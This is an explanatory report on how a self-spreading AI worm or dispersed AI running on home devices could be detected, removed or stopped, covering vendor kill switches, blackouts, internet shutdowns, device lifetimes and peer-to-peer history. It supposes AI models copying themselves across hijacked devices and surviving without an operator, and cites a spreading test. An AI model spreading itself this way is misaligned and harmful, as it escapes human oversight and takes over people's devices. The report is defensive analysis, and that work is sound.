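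The peer-to-peer design let some networks survive the loss of their operators. Chinese police arrested Mozi's suspected developers in 2021, but the network of routers and video recorders kept spreading for two more years. It collapsed in August 2023, after someone with access to the developers' private key sent the devices an update that switched the malware off. The security company ESET, which found the update, suspected that either the developers or the Chinese authorities had sent it.

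An AI worm with no operator would leave police with no such key to obtain and no one to arrest. Its groups would still need to find one another, which would help investigators. In a group of 15 boxes that share a model, each box exchanges data with at least two others, so defenders who examine one box in a laboratory can trace the rest of its group.

### What owners and internet providers would notice

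Running a model continuously makes a device warmer and slower and increases its electricity use, more noticeably on some devices than on others. A gaming card that draws 350 watts all day has loud fans and raises a typical American home's electricity use by more than a quarter. Its owner would probably notice stuttering games or a higher electricity bill.

A hijacked television box gives much weaker signs. At full load it draws only about 5 to 10 watts, or two to four cents' worth of electricity a day. Its share of the 26-billion-parameter model takes up nearly 1 GB of its 4 GB of memory, which could make video stutter. But owners of cheap boxes are used to stuttering, and few would suspect an AI model.

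An internet provider would see the traffic from installing the model, which is about 1 GB per box, or 4.5 GB for the eight-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's spreading test. A household downloads more than that in two evenings of streaming video, so the amount alone would not stand out much. A television box that sends gigabytes to other homes is more unusual, because these boxes normally receive data and send very little.

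Traffic is lighter once the model is running. Even with a hidden state as large as Llama 2 70B's, each box would send about 550 MB a day at 0.39 tokens a second, plus 164 MB for every 10,000 prompt tokens. The messages would go to the same few homes at all hours, including when nobody was watching television, and a provider that looked for this pattern could find it.

Providers may have less reason to look for infected devices than they did with Aisuru. In October 2025 Krebs reported that Aisuru's attacks sent so much traffic out of infected American homes that they slowed other customers' connections. That cost the providers money and gave them a reason to act. Other customers would not notice a box that sends half a gigabyte a day, so the provider might not act until the police or a security company asked it to.

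## What device makers and app stores can switch off remotely

An internet provider can block a hijacked device's traffic, but the companies that make its software can often change what runs on it. Apple, Google and Microsoft use this power mostly to fix flaws and remove malware. They could also use it against an AI worm or a model that the owner installed on purpose.

### Signed software

A developer who distributes Mac apps gets a certificate from Apple that links the developer's identity to a pair of cryptographic keys. The developer's computer calculates a hash of the app, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one byte, and signs the hash with the private key. The buyer's Mac recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check fails, someone has changed the app since the developer signed it.

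Apple can revoke the certificate a developer uses to sign Mac apps, which can stop every app signed with it. Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks new software, looks online for revoked certificates, according to Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac*. If Apple has withdrawn an app's authorization, the Mac warns that the app will damage the computer.

Apple has two more selective tools, notarization and XProtect. Under notarization, developers send Apple each version of an app for a malware scan before they distribute it. XProtect, the Mac's built-in scanner, compares apps with a list of known malware. According to Kandji's *macOS Security Features*, Macs check for a new list every day, and company administrators can't turn XProtect off. A Mac moves known malware to the Bin, but its owner can still choose to open an app that Apple has never checked.

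Revocation can also disable harmless software. In August 2020 Apple mistakenly closed the developer Charlie Monroe's account, and Monroe's apps stopped opening until Apple restored the account. Days later, The Eclectic Light Company's *Heavy hand on the kill switch* (2020) asked whether users could still trust Apple if they saw a message on their Macs telling them to delete an app they used daily.

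### Scanning, updates and locks

The main tool on Android is Google Play Protect. It scans all the apps on a device once a day, wherever they came from, according to Google's *On-device protections*. It automatically removes the most harmful apps and disables less harmful ones, which the owner can turn back on. Owners can also turn the scanning off. Google reports that one of Play Protect's fraud protections covers more than 2.8 billion devices.

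Google is also starting to control who may distribute Android apps. The schedule in *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) required developers who used any of seven app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand to register their apps by 30 September 2026. Google plans to extend the rule to all apps on certified Android devices worldwide in 2027. Owners will still be able to install unregistered apps from a connected computer or through a longer process with extra warnings. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without showing identification.

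Microsoft reaches PCs through Windows Update and through Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. Once a month, Windows Update normally downloads and runs Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which looks only for particular widespread threats. Microsoft can also change which software a PC trusts when it starts up. Foley (2026) reported in February that monthly Windows updates had begun to deliver new certificates for Secure Boot, which blocks untrusted code before Windows loads.

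Until recently, home users could postpone Windows updates for only five weeks before the updates installed anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft will allow users to indefinitely pause updates in Windows 11* reports that Microsoft is testing a version without that limit. Pausing updates has not usually stopped Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, from receiving new malware definitions, so Microsoft may keep much of its power to remove a worm even from the computers of people who refuse other updates.

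Some makers can disable a whole device. After looters stole televisions from a Samsung warehouse in South Africa in 2021, the company disabled them by having each set check its serial number against a list when it went online. In 2016 Samsung used an update to stop Galaxy Note 7 phones from charging because their batteries could catch fire. The American carrier Verizon at first refused to send the update because some customers might have had no other phone to use in an emergency.

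### Sefnit and Tor

In August 2013 the operators of Sefnit, a botnet that made money from fraudulent advertising clicks, began installing Tor on infected Windows PCs. Tor is a lawful program for using the internet anonymously, and the operators used its network to send orders to the botnet. The number of Tor clients grew by more than four million in just over two weeks, according to *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Batchelder, Lambert and colleagues, 2014).

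Antivirus programs removed Sefnit but left Tor running. These copies of Tor did not update themselves, so attackers could have used any serious flaw in them to get into millions of PCs. After consulting Tor's developers, Microsoft wrote a rule that recognized the background service Sefnit had set up. Microsoft's security products began using the rule in October, and its monthly removal tool began using it in November.

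Microsoft remotely removed the Tor service from computers to halt a botnet, but it left Tor's files in place, and people could still use Tor if they wanted to. *Microsoft did not remotely uninstall Tor software from computers to halt botnet* (Ron, 2014) corrected some press reports that the company had uninstalled Tor.

The cleanup reached about two million PCs, half the total, in two months, according to Help Net Security's *Sefnit Trojan endangers users even after removal*. Many of the others probably did not run Microsoft's security software. Halving the number in two months means removing a little over 1% a day, far below the roughly 21% needed to shrink an AI worm that doubles every three days. Microsoft could probably do better now, because most PCs in 2013 ran Windows 7 or XP, which, unlike current Windows, did not come with a full antivirus program.

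Microsoft can also reclassify a program that people have had for years. Rotbrow, which claimed to protect browsers from unwanted add-ons, had existed since at least 2011, and Microsoft knew of nothing malicious it had done. In 2013 Microsoft discovered that some versions installed the Sefnit malware, and it added Rotbrow to the removal tool that December. Mostly because of this change, the number of PCs cleaned per thousand scanned rose from 5.6 in the third quarter to 17.8 in the fourth.

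### Google's removals

Google first removed apps from people's phones in June 2010. Jon Oberheide, a security researcher, had described his two apps misleadingly to attract downloads and had already withdrawn them from the store. Cannings (2010), in *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature*, acknowledged that the apps were not designed for malicious use, but Google deleted the remaining copies. Oberheide (2010), in *Remote Kill and Install on Google Android*, supported the removal power but pointed out that Google could also install apps remotely.

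The next year Google used both powers against malware called DroidDream. About 260,000 people had downloaded it, according to LinuxInsider's *Google Remote-Detonates Dirty Apps, Promises to Do Better*. *An Update on Android Market Security* (Cannings, 2011) describes how Google deleted the infected apps and sent the phones a tool that undid the malware's changes without any action by the owner. The Android flaw that the malware had used was harder to fix, because phone makers and carriers had to send out that update. One reader complained in the comments on the post that their carrier had abandoned their phone.

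Google now disables apps on a much larger scale. When it disrupted the IPIDEA network in January 2026, it identified more than 600 apps containing IPIDEA's code, and Play Protect began removing them from certified devices, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. In July it acted against NetNut, a similar business with at least two million devices. Google disabled the apps involved and closed the Google accounts that NetNut used to control its malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that these and other measures cut the number of available devices by millions. It also warns that operators who lose devices tend to buy capacity from competitors.

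### The CrowdStrike update

The security company CrowdStrike accidentally showed how quickly a central update can disable computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines a faulty file that made them crash, and it withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, or less than 1% of all Windows machines. In those 78 minutes, CrowdStrike disabled more than four times as many PCs as the Sefnit cleanup reached in two months.

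Repairs took much longer because technicians had to fix many machines by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), about 99% were back online ten days later. Meanwhile, airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but not this kind of update, which was meant to respond quickly to new threats. "We don't let Microsoft do that at a corporate level," a senior IT support partner at Trane Technologies complained in Channel Futures' *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices*. CrowdStrike promised in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) to send future updates to a small group of machines first and give customers more control.

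Testing an update this way gives a worm more time to spread. If the number of copies doubles every three days, a one-day delay leaves defenders with 26% more copies to remove. That is probably worth accepting to avoid disabling millions of healthy computers.

### Devices out of reach

Off-brand Android boxes are the biggest gap. Play Protect and developer verification cover only devices that Google has certified, and most of these boxes lack certification.

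Old routers are also hard to reach remotely once their makers stop updating them, although an internet provider can often update or replace a router it supplied. No single company controls Linux computers. The organizations that publish versions of Linux send out security fixes, but owners decide whether to install them, and Linux usually has no built-in tool for removing malware.

Microsoft still has ways to reach PCs running Windows 10, although it ended normal support in October 2025. StatCounter estimated that about 40% of Windows PCs still used Windows 10 at that time. Those without the paid or enrolled extension no longer get security fixes, which makes them easier to infect. But Microsoft still lists Windows 10, and even Windows 7, among the systems its removal tool supports, and it has promised Defender updates for Windows 10 until 2028.

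The table estimates the share of devices on which a vendor could stop a particular program within a month without the owner's help. No vendor publishes such figures, so these are rough guesses based on default settings, software support and the cases above.

| Device | Company with the most control | Share within reach |
|---|---|---|
| iPhones and iPads | Apple | over 95% |
| Android phones outside China | Google | 85 to 95% |
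| Android phones in China | Phone makers | 70 to 90% |
| Macs | Apple | 85 to 95% |
| Windows PCs | Microsoft | 70 to 90% |
| Brand-name TVs and streaming boxes | Device makers or Google | 60 to 90% |
| Home routers | Internet providers or makers | 30 to 60% |
| Off-brand Android boxes | Usually none | under 10% |
| Linux PCs | None | under 10% |

Most of the devices that companies can't reach remotely are too weak to run a good model. Gaming computers are the most valuable targets for an AI worm, and more than nine in ten of those on Steam run Windows. The University of Toronto worm relied on a few machines with graphics chips to direct many weaker ones, so Microsoft could severely disrupt a similar worm in people's homes even if it couldn't reach their television boxes. It would have less control over private clusters, because many of them run Linux.

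Vendors can also block new infections. Suppose each copy of a worm would otherwise make *R* new copies, and vendors block it on a share *f* of the devices it tries to infect. The worm then dies out if:

*R*(1 − *f*) < 1

If *R* is 5, vendors need to protect more than 80% of the targets. That looks possible for Windows PCs, but not for off-brand boxes.

A device that is offline gets no updates or removal orders. CrowdStrike's faulty file never reached machines that were disconnected during those 78 minutes, and a solar-powered cluster can stay disconnected for years. The vendors' own systems also run in data centers. If a government closed every data center, it would lose Play Protect's online checks, Windows Update and Apple's revocation servers when it might most want them. It would have to clean up the devices before the closure or let those systems keep running.

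### Removing a model from willing owners

Vendors could make it much harder for ordinary people to run a local model. Apple and Google could ban model-running apps from their stores, revoke the developers' certificates or classify the apps as harmful. The model itself would be harder to remove, because its weights are data that many programs can load. A popular open-weight model also exists in dozens of quantized versions, each a different file.

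In 2021, Nvidia tried to restrict one lawful use of its gaming cards by selling versions that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed. It wanted to keep more cards available for gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that lifted the limit on one model, and by 2022 miners had found ways to bypass it entirely.

Supporters of removal could argue that the owner's consent is not enough if a model can help someone build a weapon, because other people would suffer the harm. But determined owners could override the warnings, turn off Play Protect or move to Linux. Removal would work best on people with little technical knowledge, who are probably not the most likely to misuse the model. It would also go against Sastry and colleagues' advice to leave small-scale computing alone.

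Remote deletion also raises the question of who owns the device. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles because the seller had no right to sell them. Amazon refunded the buyers, but its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, later apologized and called the decision stupid. Google's 2011 removals had a much stronger justification, yet several readers still objected that the company had not asked the owners first.

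Microsoft's response to the Sefnit malware is a better precedent for dealing with a worm that installs a lawful model. Microsoft targeted the Tor service that Sefnit had set up, without banning Tor itself. A vendor could similarly remove the copies that the worm installed and keep the ones that people chose to install.

Even a careful rule would make mistakes. If a worm infected two million of the 2.8 billion devices under Google's fraud protection, a rule that wrongly flagged one healthy device in a thousand would catch about 2.8 million of them, more than the number infected. Disabling the suspected software and letting owners restore it would do less harm than deleting it.

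### Update systems as targets

Anyone who gained control of a large vendor's update system could use it to spread AI instead of removing it. The remote installation power that Oberheide described would give an attacker access to far better hardware than a botnet of television boxes.

Attackers have already taken over the update systems of smaller companies. In 2017 the destructive malware NotPetya spread through updates to Ukrainian accounting software and then reached companies around the world. In 2020 Russian intelligence hackers added malware to an update from SolarWinds, an American maker of network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. SolarWinds had signed the altered update, so signature checks did not protect them.

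No comparable takeover of Apple's, Google's or Microsoft's update servers has become public. The closest known case is Flame, spyware discovered in 2012 that used a forged Microsoft certificate to pose as a Windows update on some networks. The largest vendors have more money to protect their signing keys than SolarWinds did, but a successful attack on one of them would affect hundreds of millions of machines.

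Giving up automatic updates would probably make devices easier to hijack overall. Kimwolf and the KV botnet spread mostly among devices that rarely get security fixes. Releasing automatic updates in stages and requiring several people to approve them would make them less dangerous while keeping most of their benefit.

### Who can compel a vendor

In the United States, courts can order companies to help investigators, but the limits of that power are unclear. In 2016 a federal judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. A judge in New York rejected a similar request, but no higher court ruled on whether the government could force a company to write such software.

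Congress can act more directly. A 2024 law prohibited app stores from distributing TikTok while it remained under Chinese control, and Apple and Google removed it for nearly four weeks in early 2025. Copies already on people's phones stayed there.

Laws in Britain and Australia let the government order companies to build technical capabilities, sometimes in secret. These laws mainly concern access to data, so they may not cover an order to delete a model. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption in Britain in 2025, after the government reportedly demanded access to encrypted backups.

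China and India have ordered companies to remove apps from their stores. Apple removed WhatsApp and Threads from its Chinese store in 2024 at the Chinese government's request, and India banned TikTok and 58 other apps in 2020. As in the American TikTok case, removing the apps from stores did not delete the copies people already had.

The United States has the most leverage over Apple, Google and Microsoft because all three are based there. China has more influence over many Android phones. Five of the seven app stores in the first stage of Google's verification program belong to Chinese companies: Honor, Transsion, vivo, Xiaomi and OPPO's parent group.

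Neither government can order a vendor to clean an off-brand box if no company still maintains its software. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act should gradually reduce this problem. From December 2027, it will require makers of most connected products sold in the EU to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. It will not apply to most boxes that people already own.

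## What consumer devices need from the grid, the internet and factories

If the data centers closed, the remaining machines would be small and scattered, but most would still depend on a few electricity grids, internet providers and chip factories. For example, no company can remotely remove unwanted software from most off-brand television boxes, but a box stops as soon as its owner's home loses power.

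### Independent and shared failures

Suppose a group keeps copies of a model on five home computers, each unavailable 5% of the time because its owner has switched it off or a part has broken. If these outages are independent, all five are unavailable at once about one three-millionth of the time.

A common-cause failure is an event that stops many machines at once. CrowdStrike's faulty update was one, and a power cut is another. If a shared cause stops every machine for a fraction *c* of the time, and each of *N* machines is otherwise unavailable for a fraction *p*, the share of time when none of them works is:

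*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ᴺ

With two hours of power cuts a year, *c*, the share of time the grid is down, is about 0.023%. Five computers on that grid are then all down about 700 times as often as they would be if they failed independently, and adding a million more on the same grid would hardly help. Moving three of the five to another grid that fails at different times would cut the share of time when all five are down to about a millionth. The reliability of a dispersed network therefore depends more on how many separate grids, internet providers and software makers it uses than on how many machines it has.

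### The Iberian blackout, hour by hour

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. An expert panel found many interacting causes, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Voltage rose quickly in Spain, and generators disconnected one after another. According to Digital Substation's account of the panel's report, the collapse took about 90 seconds and cut off 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal.

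Most power plants need electricity to start, so the grid operators began with hydroelectric plants that can start on their own and with power from France and Morocco. They built up several small grids and then joined them. The Spanish government's report dates the first reconnection to 13:07, when 31 megawatts reached customers near the French border.

The table combines that report's figures with data from two other sources. Kehoe (2025), in *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse*, used data that the testing company Ookla collects from phones. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for millions of sites, gives its traffic measurements in *How the April 28, 2025, power outage in Portugal and Spain impacted* (2025).

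| Time in Spain | Share of expected demand with power | Phones and internet |
|---|---|---|
| 12:33 | 0% | Home routers stop; internet traffic drops by about 60% |
| 13:00 | 0% | Masts with little or no backup stop |
| 14:30 | under 8% | 12% of users on the worst-hit mobile network have no signal |
| 17:30 | 12% | Internet traffic is about 80% below the previous week's |
| 21:30 | 40% | More than half of mobile users in many regions have no signal |
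| 00:00 | 61% | Mobile service is returning along with the power |
| 06:00 | over 92% | More than half of users in parts of Andalusia still have no signal |
| 07:00 | 99.95% | Power is back almost everywhere |

Mobile service was at its worst when power had already returned to 40% of demand, because the batteries at many masts had run out before grid power returned. The figure of more than half applies to the worst-hit regions. Nationwide, the worst-hit Spanish network probably lost about a third of its users, judging by a comparison in *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025), which covers Portugal.

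In Portugal, the results varied widely between operators. At the worst point, just over 16% of MEO's users had no signal. DIGI, a newer operator with little backup, lost more than 90% within four hours and did not recover for over a day.

On the connections that still worked, the typical delay rose from about 22 to 40 milliseconds in Spain and from 20 to 50 in Portugal, according to Cloudflare. A model split across homes would have run at roughly half speed, even on machines that still had power.

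The central parts of the internet did much better than homes. *When the Lights Went Out* (Hohlfeld) reports that traffic at four large exchange points, where networks pass data to one another, fell by 33 to 70% within minutes, then settled at about the level of an ordinary night. In *How RIS Saw the Iberian Power Outage*, Aben and de Kock (2025) found no significant change in their routing data from the region, even though people at home had no internet.

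Dispersed household hardware is less reliable in a power cut than the data centers it would replace, because data centers and internet exchange points have generators and most homes do not. A network of television boxes in Spain would have stopped at 12:33, when the blackout began, while a nearby data center kept working. One large data center was an exception, because its diesel generators began to fail hours into the blackout. Hohlfeld found that this failure disturbed routing around the world more than the blackout itself did.

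The blackout also affected less than 1% of the world's population and barely disrupted the rest of Europe's grid. It would have had little effect on an AI network with members on every continent. But splitting a model across continents, which best protects it from a blackout, also makes it slowest because data takes longer to travel between its parts.

### How long equipment runs without mains power

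| Equipment | Time without mains power |
|---|---|
| Desktop computer, television box, home router | None |
| Phone | About a day of ordinary use, or 1.5 hours of running a model nonstop |
| Laptop with a 60 Wh battery | Most of a day of light use, or about an hour of running a model |
| Mobile mast, Portugal | Two to eight hours |
| Mobile mast, United Kingdom | Under an hour for about 80% of masts; at least six hours for 5% |
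| Data center | Usually a day or more, and longer with fuel deliveries |

The phone's 1.5 hours follow from the 9.5 watts that Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured on an iPhone. The Portuguese figure comes from INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, and the British ones come from *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The laptop and data-center figures are rough estimates.

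A home router draws about 10 watts, so a small backup battery can run it for hours. The connection then works as long as the provider's equipment also has power.

Ofcom estimates that keeping emergency calls available to almost everyone in Britain for four hours of a power cut would cost about £1 billion. Spain's government plans to require four hours of mobile coverage for 75% of the population during a power cut, phased in over three years, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026). Four hours into the 2025 blackout, power had been restored to only 8% of Spanish demand, so the rule would have delayed most of the loss of signal, not prevented it.

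### The networks that homes share

A message from one home to another in a different country depends on several shared systems:

- The access provider connects each home to the internet.
- Exchange points, usually inside data centers, let providers pass traffic to one another.
- The backbone carries traffic over long distances. Submarine cables carry nearly all of it between continents.
- The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as a website's into a numerical address.
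- The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) is the routing system in which networks announce which addresses they can reach.

A government that closed every data center, not only those used for AI, would close most exchange points too. Mistakes can also cut off working machines. In October 2021 a faulty change at Facebook withdrew the company's BGP routes, and its services disappeared from the internet for about six hours. Peer-to-peer programs can work without DNS if they keep lists of one another's numerical addresses, but they still need routing.

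### Two shutdowns in Iran

On 8 January 2026, during anti-government protests, Iran's authorities cut off their country of 90 million people from the global internet. They also shut down domestic networks and phone services, according to *Total Blackout* (2026) by Filterwatch, a project that monitors the Iranian internet. Nearly two weeks later, the network-monitoring company Kentik described the shutdown as still almost complete.

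The authorities cut international access again on 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that this time they left the domestic network running. The near-total cut lasted 88 days. On 28 May, two days after it ended, traffic was only about 60% of its level before January, according to Filterwatch (2026).

Cloudflare (2026) found that most Iranian IP addresses stayed in global routing tables while the traffic vanished. This suggests that the authorities filtered traffic rather than disconnecting the networks. Filtering let them exempt chosen people and organizations. Madory describes in *Internet and Airstrikes* how they then cracked down on Iranians who shared this access.

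A model running on one home computer in Iran could have kept working through both shutdowns, as long as the computer had electricity. A model shared by a group of homes would have stopped working in January. In March and April, it could in principle have kept working inside Iran if the filters let traffic pass between homes, but it could not have used machines abroad.

Cloudflare's *Shutdown season* lists government-ordered internet shutdowns in Libya, Iran, Iraq, Syria and Panama in the second quarter of 2025 alone. But each government can cut off only its own country, and Iran, for example, has about 1% of the world's people. To shut down a worldwide network this way, many governments would have to act at the same time, including some that are hostile to one another.

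### Cable cuts

The effect of damage to submarine cables depends on how many other routes exist. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable, and the main island waited about five weeks for a repair. In March 2024 damage to four cables off Côte d'Ivoire disrupted the internet in about a dozen African countries. Cuts in the Red Sea in September 2025 mostly slowed connections between Asia, the Middle East and Europe, because operators could reroute traffic.

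A country can also lose its internet connection because of a failure elsewhere. Morocco kept its electricity during the Iberian blackout, but much of its international traffic passes through Spain. Madory (2025), in *Lunes Sin Luz*, found that the operator Orange Maroc lost all its usual international providers that day.

This damage doesn't stop a computer from running a model it already holds. The damage can split a worldwide network into pieces, but each piece can keep running the model if it has a complete copy and enough machines. Home AI is therefore much harder to stop with network cuts if each machine holds a whole model than if one large model is spread over many countries.

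### Satellites and local networks

Satellite internet avoids the local provider but still needs electricity and ground stations. When Starlink's Madrid station lost traffic during the blackout, the company rerouted Spanish customers' traffic through London and Milan. Madory found that customers who could power their dishes stayed online. Starlink use in Spain and Portugal rose 35% above average that day, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Human Progress.

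A single fault can also interrupt Starlink service worldwide, as a software failure in its central network did for about two and a half hours in July 2025. Newer satellites can connect directly to ordinary phones, but Ofcom says their coverage and capacity need more study before they can substitute for backup power at mobile masts.

Neighbors can also build a mesh network, in which each device passes on messages for the others. A Wi-Fi mesh can be fast enough to run a split model within a street or village if every device on the route has power. Long-range radio meshes reach several kilometers but are much slower. Meshtastic, a popular hobbyist system, sends about one kilobit a second at its default setting. A split model the size of Llama 2 70B passes on 16 KB for each token, which would take about two minutes per hop at that speed. Sending a finished 500-word answer would take less than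 half a minute per hop.

After a disaster, a village would do better to put a complete model on one solar-powered computer and send only questions and answers by radio.

### How long the devices last

Without new hardware, even a network with secure power and connections shrinks. Good public figures on device lifetimes are scarce, and the available ones measure different things:

| Device | Failure or replacement |
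|---|---|
| Phones | Owners typically replace them after three to four years, often while they still work |
| Laptops | 31% failed within three years, a third of them through accidents (SquareTrade, a warranty company, 2009) |
| Graphics chips in constant use | About one fault a year for every ten chips (Meta's Llama 3 training run, 2024) |
| Solid-state drives in servers | About 1% fail each year (Backblaze, a storage company) |

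The laptop figure is old, and many of the faults in Meta's run did not permanently destroy a chip. Phones and most computers store the weights in flash memory, which wears out mainly from writing, while running a model mostly involves reading. But flash slowly loses its contents without power. The industry standard for consumer drives requires only that a worn drive keep its data for a year unpowered at 30 °C, so an old computer left without power is a poor long-term archive.

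If each device has the same chance of failing every year and nobody replaces any, the number left after *t* years is:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × *e*^(−*t*/*τ*)

Here *N*₀ is the starting number and *τ* the mean life.

| Mean life | Half gone after | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.8 years | 29% | 8% |
| 8 years | 5.5 years | 54% | 29% |
| 12 years | 8.3 years | 66% | 43% |

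If devices last four years on average, 92% of them are gone within ten years. A botnet of two million television boxes would shrink to about 164,000 in that time. In the first year it would lose around 1,200 boxes a day, and its operators would have to hijack about as many new ones to keep it at full size.

Four years is probably too low an estimate of how long devices would last in a world without new ones. People discard many phones that still work. If they couldn't buy replacements, they would keep their phones longer and take parts from broken ones. If the laptops in SquareTrade's data kept failing at the same rate, they would last about eight years on average.

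The formula also leaves out aging. Real devices tend to fail more often as they get older, so fewer are lost at first and many more later. In one common model of wear, with the same four-year mean, 78% of the boxes still work after 2.8 years, but only about 30 of the two million still work after ten years. A small group that maintains a few good computers and keeps spares could stay running far longer than an unmaintained botnet.

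### Chips and memory

New devices depend on very few factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced processors, including those in iPhones and Nvidia's graphics cards. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90% of the working memory in phones, computers and servers. An accident, war or export ban that stopped one of these companies would affect the supply of new chips for every kind of device at once, including data center servers.

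The memory shortage of 2026 is a milder example. AI data centers have been buying so much memory that too little is left for consumer devices. Phone makers shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter, down a record 22% from a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Counterpoint, another research firm, estimated a 20% fall and also blamed memory costs, according to Rojas's *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (2026).

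IDC expects phone shipments to fall further in 2027, to 953 million, and the average price to rise 16.5%, to $682 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Computer shipments have fallen too, by more than 20% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports IDC's forecast for the PC market.

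The memory shortage affects the part that matters most for AI at home. Makers who fit less memory to save money make their devices worse at running models.

Despite the shortage, makers still shipped about 2.8 million phones a day that quarter, more than the total number of devices in the Kimwolf botnet. Closing the data centers could end the shortage, because memory makers would lose their biggest customers and have reason to shift production back to memory for phones and PCs. If the factories survived, home hardware might then become cheaper and better within a year or two.

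### The human cost of cutting AI off

AI on household devices can rely on the power stations, networks and chip factories that people run for their own use, so nobody has to maintain them for the AI. People value these systems highly. In Lebanon, for example, where generators power most internet equipment, the Internet Society's local chapter estimated in 2022 that one day without internet would cost the economy as much as six months of diesel for the transmission stations.

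Cutting the power is the most harmful way to stop dispersed AI. The Iberian blackout lasted less than a day in mild weather, and The Portugal Post's *Portugal's Internet and Phone Networks Caught in Power Grid Crisis* reports at least one death in Portugal and seven in Spain. Cleaning up a large botnet takes weeks or months, much longer than the 72 hours of supplies that the European Commission advises households to keep (Euronews, 2026). A power cut also doesn't delete the weights stored on a device, so a model can run again once the power returns. At best, a blackout would give defenders a few hours or days.

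Governments have been more willing to cut the internet. By mid-April, Iran's second shutdown was already the longest national one since Libya's in 2011, according to Kentik (2026), and it continued for more than a month after that. Exemptions and a working domestic network kept some services available while most people were cut off from the outside world. A government may therefore shut down a network despite the cost, especially if it thinks its survival is at stake. A democracy facing an AI worm might find a shutdown much harder to justify, and its government could later use the filters put in place for it to silence critics.

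If an internet provider can identify the homes with infected devices, it can disconnect only those, which does far less harm than a wider shutoff. A provider can't detect a complete model running on an offline computer, because the computer sends no internet traffic. The owner can keep using that model until the hardware fails, but the model can't spread or attack anything over the internet while the computer stays offline.

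## What happened to peer-to-peer networks after legal suppression

For more than 25 years, courts and governments have tried to shut down networks that run on ordinary people's computers. Most were peer-to-peer networks, whose members serve one another directly instead of through a central server, and most carried pirated music and films. One stopped working everywhere when its company switched off the servers, but others outlived the companies that created them.

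### Napster's central index

Napster, launched in June 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' machines, but the company ran the directory. Whenever a user logged on, the program sent the names of that user's music files to one of about 150 company servers, according to the trial court's *DMCA Ruling*. The Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc* (2001) explains that a server compared each search with its list of file names and sent back the internet address of someone who had the song, and the two computers then connected directly.

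Record companies sued Napster in December 1999. The trial judge found that up to 87% of the files on Napster might be copyrighted and ordered the company to stop helping people copy them. The appeals court upheld most of that order in February 2001, when Napster had 26.4 million users. In July the company switched off its servers, and all sharing on the network stopped because users could no longer find one another.

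Volunteers had already worked out how Napster's servers communicated and written a free replacement, OpenNap. It became popular after Napster closed, but anyone who ran an OpenNap server faced the same legal risk, and its use soon declined.

### Gnutella, Kazaa and LimeWire

Two programmers at Nullsoft, a company owned by AOL, released Gnutella in March 2000. AOL quickly withdrew it, but thousands of people had already downloaded it, and other programmers wrote compatible programs. Gnutella has no index, so a computer sends a search to its neighbors, which pass it on to theirs until one has the file or the search expires. A search could reach more than 8,000 computers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *File-Sharing Software and Copyright Infringement* (2005).

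Kazaa and Grokster used a different system, FastTrack, which picked some users' computers to act as temporary directories for those around them. The companies owned none of these computers.

In 2003 the US District Court for the Central District of California cleared Grokster and StreamCast, the maker of a Gnutella program, in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*. The judge noted that if either company closed and switched off all the computers it controlled, "users of their products could continue sharing files with little or no interruption". The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the result in June 2005. It held that a company that distributes a product to promote copyright infringement is liable for what its users copy, but it did not ban software without an index.

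Grokster closed that November, and Kazaa's owners agreed the next year to pay the record and film companies more than $100 million. Meanwhile, Gnutella grew from 1.8 million computers in June 2005 to more than three million in January 2006. Many of its users ran LimeWire, the most popular Gnutella program.

In October 2010 a court ordered LimeWire's maker to disable searching and sharing in the program. Anonymous programmers soon released a version that worked without the company's servers and ignored its remote settings, but most users did not switch to it. In surveys by the market research company NPD, LimeWire's share of Americans who used peer-to-peer services for music fell from 56% to 32% in one quarter. The network could keep running without LimeWire's maker, but many users had relied on the company's software.

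### How BitTorrent finds a file without a server

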